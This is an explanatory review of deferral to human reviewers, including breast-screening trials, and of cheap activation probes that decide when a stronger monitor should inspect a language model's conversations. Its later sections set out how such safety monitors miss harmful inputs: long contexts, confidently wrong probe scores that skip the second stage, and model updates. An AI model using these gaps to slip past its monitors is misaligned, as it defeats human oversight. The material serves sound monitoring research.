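With dropout, weighting by confidence cut the number of deferred pixels by two-thirds and caught slightly more errors. This fits the earlier evidence that mutual information misses ambiguous cases, because the weighting adds confidence back in. With test-time augmentation, the weighting made almost no difference. The deferral rule therefore mattered as much as the uncertainty estimate only where the estimate was weak.

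The gap between the dropout and augmentation estimates is also uncertain. Dropout's AUROC for errors was 0.722 in the main comparison, against 0.881 for augmentation, but it was 0.838 in another of Maganti's experiments with the same number of passes. The test set had only 20 photographs, and no human took part. Even the rule that flags the fewest pixels would give a reviewer about 29,000 scattered pixels per image, which is hardly practical.

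### How accurate the reviewer must be

Deferral improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the deferred cases. In the river study, the classifier was right on 93.05 per cent of the days that the six-signal model deferred, so that is the reviewer's break-even accuracy. A simulated reviewer with 90 per cent accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 per cent, and one with 95 per cent accuracy raised it to 93.6 per cent. The deferred days were no harder than average, because the cost rule defers many predictions that are probably right but would have serious consequences if wrong.

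The break-even point for cost differs from the one for accuracy. A reviewer with 70 per cent accuracy reduced overall accuracy to 84.2 per cent, yet the cost was 1.563 per day once the rule took the reviewer's accuracy into account. That is lower than the 2.6 for the unadjusted classifier, but higher than the 0.596 for the classifier with an adjusted cut-off and no reviewer.

A reviewer's usual accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people to decide whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had previously been right on about 96 per cent of a collection of these images. Participants recruited online were right on only about 60 per cent of the images that the AI deferred, and did no better than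 chance on the deferred images it had classified wrongly.

The AI was right on 57.7 per cent of the images it deferred. Weighting the participants' results to match that mix of images the AI got right and wrong gives them an accuracy of about 60 per cent, so deferral would gain roughly two percentage points. If they had kept their usual 96 per cent accuracy, the gain would have been 38 points.

A system can instead learn where reviewers do better than the AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, called CoDoC. It uses past cases with the AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates how often the AI and the doctor are right, for patients with and without the disease. It then defers at the scores where the doctor does better.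 A case the AI is uncertain about therefore stays with the AI if doctors do worse on such cases.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It reduced false alarms for three of them without missing significantly more disease. For the two most accurate systems, even a deferral rule fitted directly to the test cases hardly improved on the AI alone, because the radiologists would have added too little at any confidence score.

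### When reviewers have limited time

If reviewers cannot see every case that the cost rule would defer, they should start with those that have the largest expected savings. The expected saving is the left-hand side of the cost rule minus the right-hand side. With the river costs and a perfect reviewer, reviewing a safe prediction with a 5 per cent chance of error saves 5 − 1 = 4. Reviewing a warm prediction with a 45 per cent chance of error saves 1.35 − 1 = 0.35, so it should be reviewed later even though it is nine times as likely to be wrong.

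Each additional review in this order saves no more than the one before it, so a clinic that doubles its reviewing time should expect less than double the benefit. In practice, the best score can depend on how many cases reviewers can see. Yu and colleagues found that confidence-based scores gave the lowest cost when reviewers saw 15 to 50 per cent of the days, but a model trained directly on the weather and river measurements did better at 5 to 10 per cent.

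This reasoning assumes that one review does not affect the next, but reviewers get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, compared with a typical workload of 50. Its deferral method tracks accumulated workload because each review can lower the reviewer's accuracy on later cases. A review that would be only slightly worthwhile on its own can therefore do more harm than good if it tires the reviewer before a more important case.

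### How people respond to a deferral

CoDoC's results come from historical readings, so they depend on doctors treating a deferred case like any other. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 participants, who each judged 80 deferred images. Accuracy was 58.4 per cent when the image came with no message and 61.9 per cent when participants were told only that the AI had deferred. Participants may have concentrated harder after learning of the deferral because they expected a difficult image.

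Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On images the AI had classified wrongly, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Similarly, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a low-confidence model's top two answers adopted its suggestion in 61 per cent of the cases where the model was wrong. But those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9 per cent of the time, so hiding the suggestion would not have led to the right answer in most of these cases.

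A deferral message can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

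| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. A better uncertainty score would not have solved this problem, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and about 89 per cent of the hidden predictions were wrong.

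The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the increase in missed treatments. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and only 2 points among those who had. This difference suggests training could help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

The mix of deferred cases can affect reviewers too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral systems tend to send reviewers a disproportionate number of cases from rare classes. A confidence threshold meant to defer 10 per cent of chest X-rays deferred 48 per cent of those showing a collapsed lung. That may be desirable, since these are the cases a hospital least wants to miss, but it gives reviewers an unusual mix.

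Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced set. The proposed explanation is that people expect a more even mix and begin to doubt their answers after a long run of the same one. The participants were not doctors, and the explanation comes from exploratory analysis. Still, the result means that the reviewer's accuracy in the cost rule may depend on which cases the rule defers.

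### Trials in breast screening

The largest tests with working doctors have been in breast screening. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although few show cancer. If a system calls a mammogram normal, the probability that the system is wrong is the probability that the patient has cancer, so sorting mammograms by cancer risk applies the cost rule directly.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. The AI tagged low-risk mammograms as normal and raised an alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal that it had rated highly suspicious. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.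 Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so some of the difference may reflect that choice despite the adjustment.

The radiologists still read every mammogram, which allows an estimate of how many cancers they would have missed by skipping the ones tagged normal. In the AI group, 154,891 mammograms had that tag, and the radiologists found 20 cancers among them. By the cost rule, reading these mammograms is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is worse than doing about 7,700 readings, before counting the 1,905 recalls they led to. Alerts led to cancer diagnoses far more often. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and rejected just over half, but those they accepted led to 204 diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts shown.

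A system can also select mammograms by uncertainty instead of risk. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study that measured uncertainty as the entropy of the AI's prediction for one region of the breast. Radiologists read the examinations with uncertain predictions, which were 61.9 per cent of the total, and cancer detection and recall rates were about the same as with standard double reading. The AI's AUROC for cancer was 0.87 on the uncertain examinations and 0.96 on the others, so entropy identified the harder ones.

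The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial with more than 100,000 Swedish women. In the AI group, low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, an interim analysis found 44 per cent less reading work. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports the final results for cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed: 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. With about 50,000 women in each group, that is roughly 78 cancers against 88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that radiologists can safely spend less time on low-risk mammograms than that AI reduces missed cancers. It did not test having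 AI read mammograms alone.

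## Can a cheap probe decide when a language model needs closer oversight?

A probe can identify when a language model needs closer oversight well enough to replace most calls to a stronger monitor. Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models, and Anthropic has run a probe-based system on production traffic. Probes are less reliable on text that differs from their training data, and their uncertainty poorly predicts which cases a stronger monitor would get right. In the one direct test on language models, adding Bayesian uncertainty made almost no difference.

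### How a probe reads a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each token at every layer. These vectors are its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on them, for example to judge whether a conversation could lead to serious harm. The simplest kind averages a weighted sum of the activations over all tokens:

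score = sigmoid( (1/T) Σ θ·aₜ )

where aₜ is the activation vector of token t, T is the number of tokens and θ holds the learned weights. An attention probe also learns how much each token should count in the average.

The model already computes its activations when it answers the user, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an attention probe on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 needs about 16,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. Usually, the probe scores every conversation and the larger monitor reads only those the probe is unsure about.

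Like a Bayesian last layer, a probe is a small head on a frozen backbone, but it often reads a middle layer (here, layer 31 of 80) and usually gives a single score with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A conversation unlike anything in the training data can therefore get a confident score, such as 0.01 or 0.99. The last-layer Laplace formulas would apply directly to the averaging probe, which is logistic regression on fixed features, but McKenzie and colleagues, Google and Anthropic all use the score alone.

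### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes entirely on synthetic text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 short messages in four languages and various tones, based on pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations. One pair contrasts a town whose chemical plant is illegally polluting the sea with a school whose pupils have lost interest in composting. They removed ambiguous messages and many that contained telltale words, but a classifier that only counted words still labelled 88.9 per cent of the training messages correctly.

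The probe did much better than a word-count classifier on other datasets, so it had learned more than vocabulary. But single words could still cause errors. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

The six test datasets included medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health and requests for harmful help. The probe's average AUROC for telling high-stakes from low-stakes text was 0.916, compared with 0.877 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to do the same. The prompted 70-billion-parameter model did better than the probe, but the paper reports its average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the size of the gap is unclear. The probe did worst on the mental health posts, where nearly every language-model monitor beat it, and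 the researchers do not know why.

These results probably overstate how well the probe would do on ordinary traffic. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations as well as the training messages, and the researchers discarded those it rated between 4 and 7 out of 10. The tests therefore leave out the ambiguous conversations, which a system would most need to escalate. However, adding only 32 labelled examples from the new setting clearly improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

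At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55 per cent. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 430 conversations in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. Blocking users on that basis would be unacceptable, but a larger monitor could read the flagged conversations using only about 1 per cent of the computation needed to read everything. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that an initial filter could accept a false-positive rate of 20 to 40 per cent. That would catch more high-stakes conversations, but the larger monitor would have to read at least a fifth of all conversations.

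The researchers measured the gain from escalation by sending the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a larger monitor, then averaging the two monitors' scores. With a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter monitor, escalating 40 per cent of conversations gave the same AUROC as running that monitor on all of them. Most combinations beat both the probe and the larger monitor, even when the larger monitor was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The prompted 70-billion-parameter model was the main exception. Combining it with the probe saved computation but did not improve on the model's best result.

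McKenzie and colleagues used the median score because the probe was poorly calibrated. It usually underestimated the stakes, so a score of 0.5 did not mark the point of greatest doubt. The median was a reasonable substitute only because half of each test set was high-stakes. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median conversation would be low-stakes, and the middle 10 per cent of scores would include almost none of the high-stakes ones. The researchers say they would not recommend this selection rule for a deployed system.

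### Predicting whether a second opinion will help

A probe can be unsure about a conversation that the larger monitor would also get wrong. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore predict the benefit of the call itself. They define the delegation value of a conversation as

v = (probability the larger monitor gives the correct label) − (probability the probe gives it)

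If the larger monitor gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the probe gives it 0.4, v is 0.5. A negative v means that calling the larger monitor would make the answer worse. Computing v requires the correct label, which a running system does not have, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe on the same activations to predict v. If the prediction is above a threshold, the system calls the larger monitor and uses its score instead of the first probe's. This is close to the cost rule for human review, except that v gives equal weight to missed dangers and false alarms.

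They set the threshold with Learn then Test so that, with 90 per cent confidence, the share of conversations escalated stays within a set limit. The system can then decide whether to escalate each conversation as it arrives, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had to rank a whole batch first.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of the same datasets, using probes on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the larger monitor. With a budget of 35 per cent, AUROC was 4.0 points higher and accuracy 2.8 points higher than with uncertainty-based escalation. When they ranked whole batches by predicted delegation value, the gains were 3.8 and 2.8 points, so nearly all the improvement came from better choices about which conversations to escalate.

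Two conversations show how the choices differ. The budget here was 20 per cent, or about 25 conversations from a batch of 128.

| | Report on a wrist scan | Conversation about damaging someone's car |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | low-stakes | high-stakes |
| Probe's score | 0.051 | close to 0 |
| Larger monitor's score | about 1 | about 1 |
| Delegation value | −0.95 | +1.00 |
| Rank by uncertainty | 24th | 100th |
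| Uncertainty rule | escalates | does not escalate |
| Delegation-value rule | does not escalate | escalates |

Escalating the wrist scan would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. But the probe's score of 0.051 indicated about 95 per cent confidence that the report was low-stakes. The report ranked 24th for uncertainty only because the rule measures distance from the median, and a rule based on plain confidence might not have escalated it. The car conversation is stronger evidence for delegation value. The first probe gave a wrong answer with high confidence, so no confidence threshold could have caught the mistake without escalating nearly everything.

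The comparison also favours the new method because Pona and colleagues trained the delegation-value probe on 1,380 labelled conversations from the four test datasets, but trained the safety probe only on synthetic messages. McKenzie and colleagues had already found that a few dozen such conversations improve a safety probe. A fair test would give both methods the same labels, as Yu and colleagues argued about deferral in their river study. Some of the 4.0-point gap might disappear if the safety probe were retrained on those 1,380 conversations.

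Results for the separate datasets suggest that much of the delegation-value rule's advantage came from learning which kinds of conversation the larger monitor handles better. With a 20 per cent budget, the uncertainty rule escalated 35 per cent of the conversations about software tools, where a call to the larger monitor raised the probability of the correct label by an average of 0.16. It escalated only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, where the average gain was 0.49. The delegation-value rule escalated 8 per cent of the software conversations and 32 per cent of the harmful requests. Within the harmful requests, its choices were no better than the uncertainty rule's, with an average gain of 0.47. Across all four datasets, the published rates imply that the delegation-value rule gained nearly 60 per cent more in total than the uncertainty rule, with about a sixth fewer calls.

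### When the second monitor is weak

Pona and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second monitor that was worse than the probe on average. This monitor was the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, now prompted to judge the conversations itself. At the 35 per cent budget, the advantage over uncertainty-based escalation grew to 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy.

The average delegation value was negative on all four datasets, between −0.10 and −0.29, but the conversations that the new rule escalated had positive average values on every dataset, from 0.06 to 0.23. The lowest of these, for medical reports, was negative in one of three training runs. The conversations that the uncertainty rule escalated had negative average values on both medical datasets, so escalating them did more harm than good on average.

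The new rule can also leave part of its budget unused. With the weak monitor and a budget of 80 per cent, it escalated only about 35 per cent of conversations, because further calls had not improved results on separate labelled data. A rule that must escalate a fixed share has to keep making calls even when they make results worse. Averaging the two scores limits the harm, but every call still uses compute.

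A developer can also set a minimum accuracy and have the method search for the threshold that meets it with the fewest calls. With the stronger monitor and a target of 80 per cent accuracy, thresholds chosen using a statistical test missed the target in 5.6 per cent of 500 random splits of the data, within the permitted 10 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent for thresholds chosen without one. However, the method found no acceptable threshold in a third of the splits. When it did find one, it escalated 45 per cent of conversations on average, compared with 21 per cent for thresholds chosen without the test.

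Another option is to do more computation in the probe before calling another model. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and stop if its score is clearly high or low. Otherwise they add terms that multiply activations, first in pairs and then in larger groups, until the score is clear or no terms remain. On a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, this method performed as well as computing every term, while using slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. But every term uses the same activations, so the extra computation doesn't replace a second model's independent processing of the text.

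### Calibration and ranking on language models

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether such a judge's verdict was right, using the Brier score as the loss. The probes take as input the activations at the last token of the judge's response, usually from a middle layer.

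The table compares the judge's stated confidence (first in each cell) with the probe (second). The probes were trained on the same kind of data as the first dataset, but not on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge | ECE, familiar data | ECE, JudgeBench | ECE, RewardBench | AUROC for errors, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.174 / 0.075 | 0.188 / 0.119 | 0.038 / 0.145 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
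| Llama, 70 billion | 0.131 / 0.025 | 0.145 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.067 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.108 / 0.028 | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.027 / 0.106 | 0.69 / 0.71 |

The probes were much better calibrated on familiar data and kept most of that advantage on JudgeBench. They also needed about a tenth of the computation of methods that ask the judge the same question ten times. They were worse calibrated on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges are right more often on this easier dataset, so their confidence, which is usually too high, is about right there, while the probes are too cautious. With a fixed threshold, this caution would cause needless escalations.

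The AUROC values in the last column matter more for escalation, and they are much less encouraging. On JudgeBench, the probe for the larger Llama judge was well calibrated but had an AUROC of only 0.58. Escalating the judge's verdicts in which the probe had the least confidence would find errors only a little more often than escalating at random.

Probes can rank errors much better on factual questions. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) tests four models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The method uses Bayesian linear regression to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's. One set of regressions is fitted to questions the model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong. For a new answer, the method computes how much better one set explains the activations than the other, and an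 ordinary logistic regression turns these comparisons into a score.

The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones. Every method after the first column also uses the model's softmax confidence.

| Model | Confidence alone | Plain probe on activations | Ordinary regression across layers | Bayesian regression across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
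| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.770 |

For two of the four models, especially Qwen, the activations clearly contained information that the model's confidence lacked. The Bayesian part added almost nothing to a plain probe. One likely reason is that training on nearly 100,000 questions left little uncertainty in the regression weights, so Bayesian and ordinary regression gave almost the same predictions. A Bayesian term might help more with a few dozen labelled examples or with unfamiliar questions, but this experiment tested neither.

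Recalibration could not have produced the gain on Qwen. It reduced the calibration error of Qwen's confidence from 0.258 to 0.013, the lowest of any method tested on that model, but that confidence still separated wrong answers from correct ones poorly.

Dakhmouche and colleagues also tested a plain probe, instead of the Bayesian method, on open-ended trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90 across the four models, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for a method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact and reasoning towards a verdict are fundamentally different settings for a probe. That could explain why probes found errors so much better on the trivia questions than on JudgeBench.

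### Probes in production

A probe can miss many more harmful requests when inputs differ from those it was trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10 per cent of harmful short prompts but 88 per cent of harmful prompts in very long inputs, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

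Changing how the probe combines its token scores fixed most of this. The selected version averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the long harmful inputs and flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless ones. A version that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the harmful inputs but flagged 44 per cent of the harmless ones. Training directly on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

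Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model. The system uses the probe's result when its score is below one threshold or above another, and sends the prompts in between to Flash. Deferring about 8 per cent of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combined system can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two figures probably refer to different thresholds. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

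The weighted error was 2.6 per cent for the probe and 2.0 per cent for Flash, but both missed 8.6 per cent of harmful short prompts. The weighted error is lower because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because harmful requests are rare and a deployed monitor should almost never interrupt ordinary users.

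Anthropic's system escalates suspicious exchanges instead of uncertain ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes those above a threshold to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. The probe escalates about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. On production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The previous version had refused 0.38 per cent.

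The system uses about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and an eighth as much as an earlier two-stage design without probes. The earlier design screened traffic with a small language model, which took about 77 per cent of the design's computation, and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. Replacing the small model with a probe that needs almost no computation and cutting escalations to 5.5 per cent would leave about 13 per cent of the original computation, which matches the reported eightfold saving. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. In 2025, Anthropic had already found that a monitor that reused the model's activations and added one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25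 per cent.

The flag rate shows that the system rarely interrupts users, but not how much harm the probe misses. If the probe confidently passes a harmful exchange, the second stage never checks it. If one in 100,000 passed exchanges were harmful, Anthropic would have to re-examine about 300,000 of them at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one.

Updating the language model can also make a probe unreliable, because the probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates, such as further fine-tuning or compression to save memory. *D²-Monitor* (2026), which monitors language models that generate text by a different process, diffusion, found that its probe still worked when the generation settings changed, but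 it leaves calibration under distribution shift as an open problem. Until there is better evidence, developers should retest both the probe and its escalation threshold on labelled conversations after each update.
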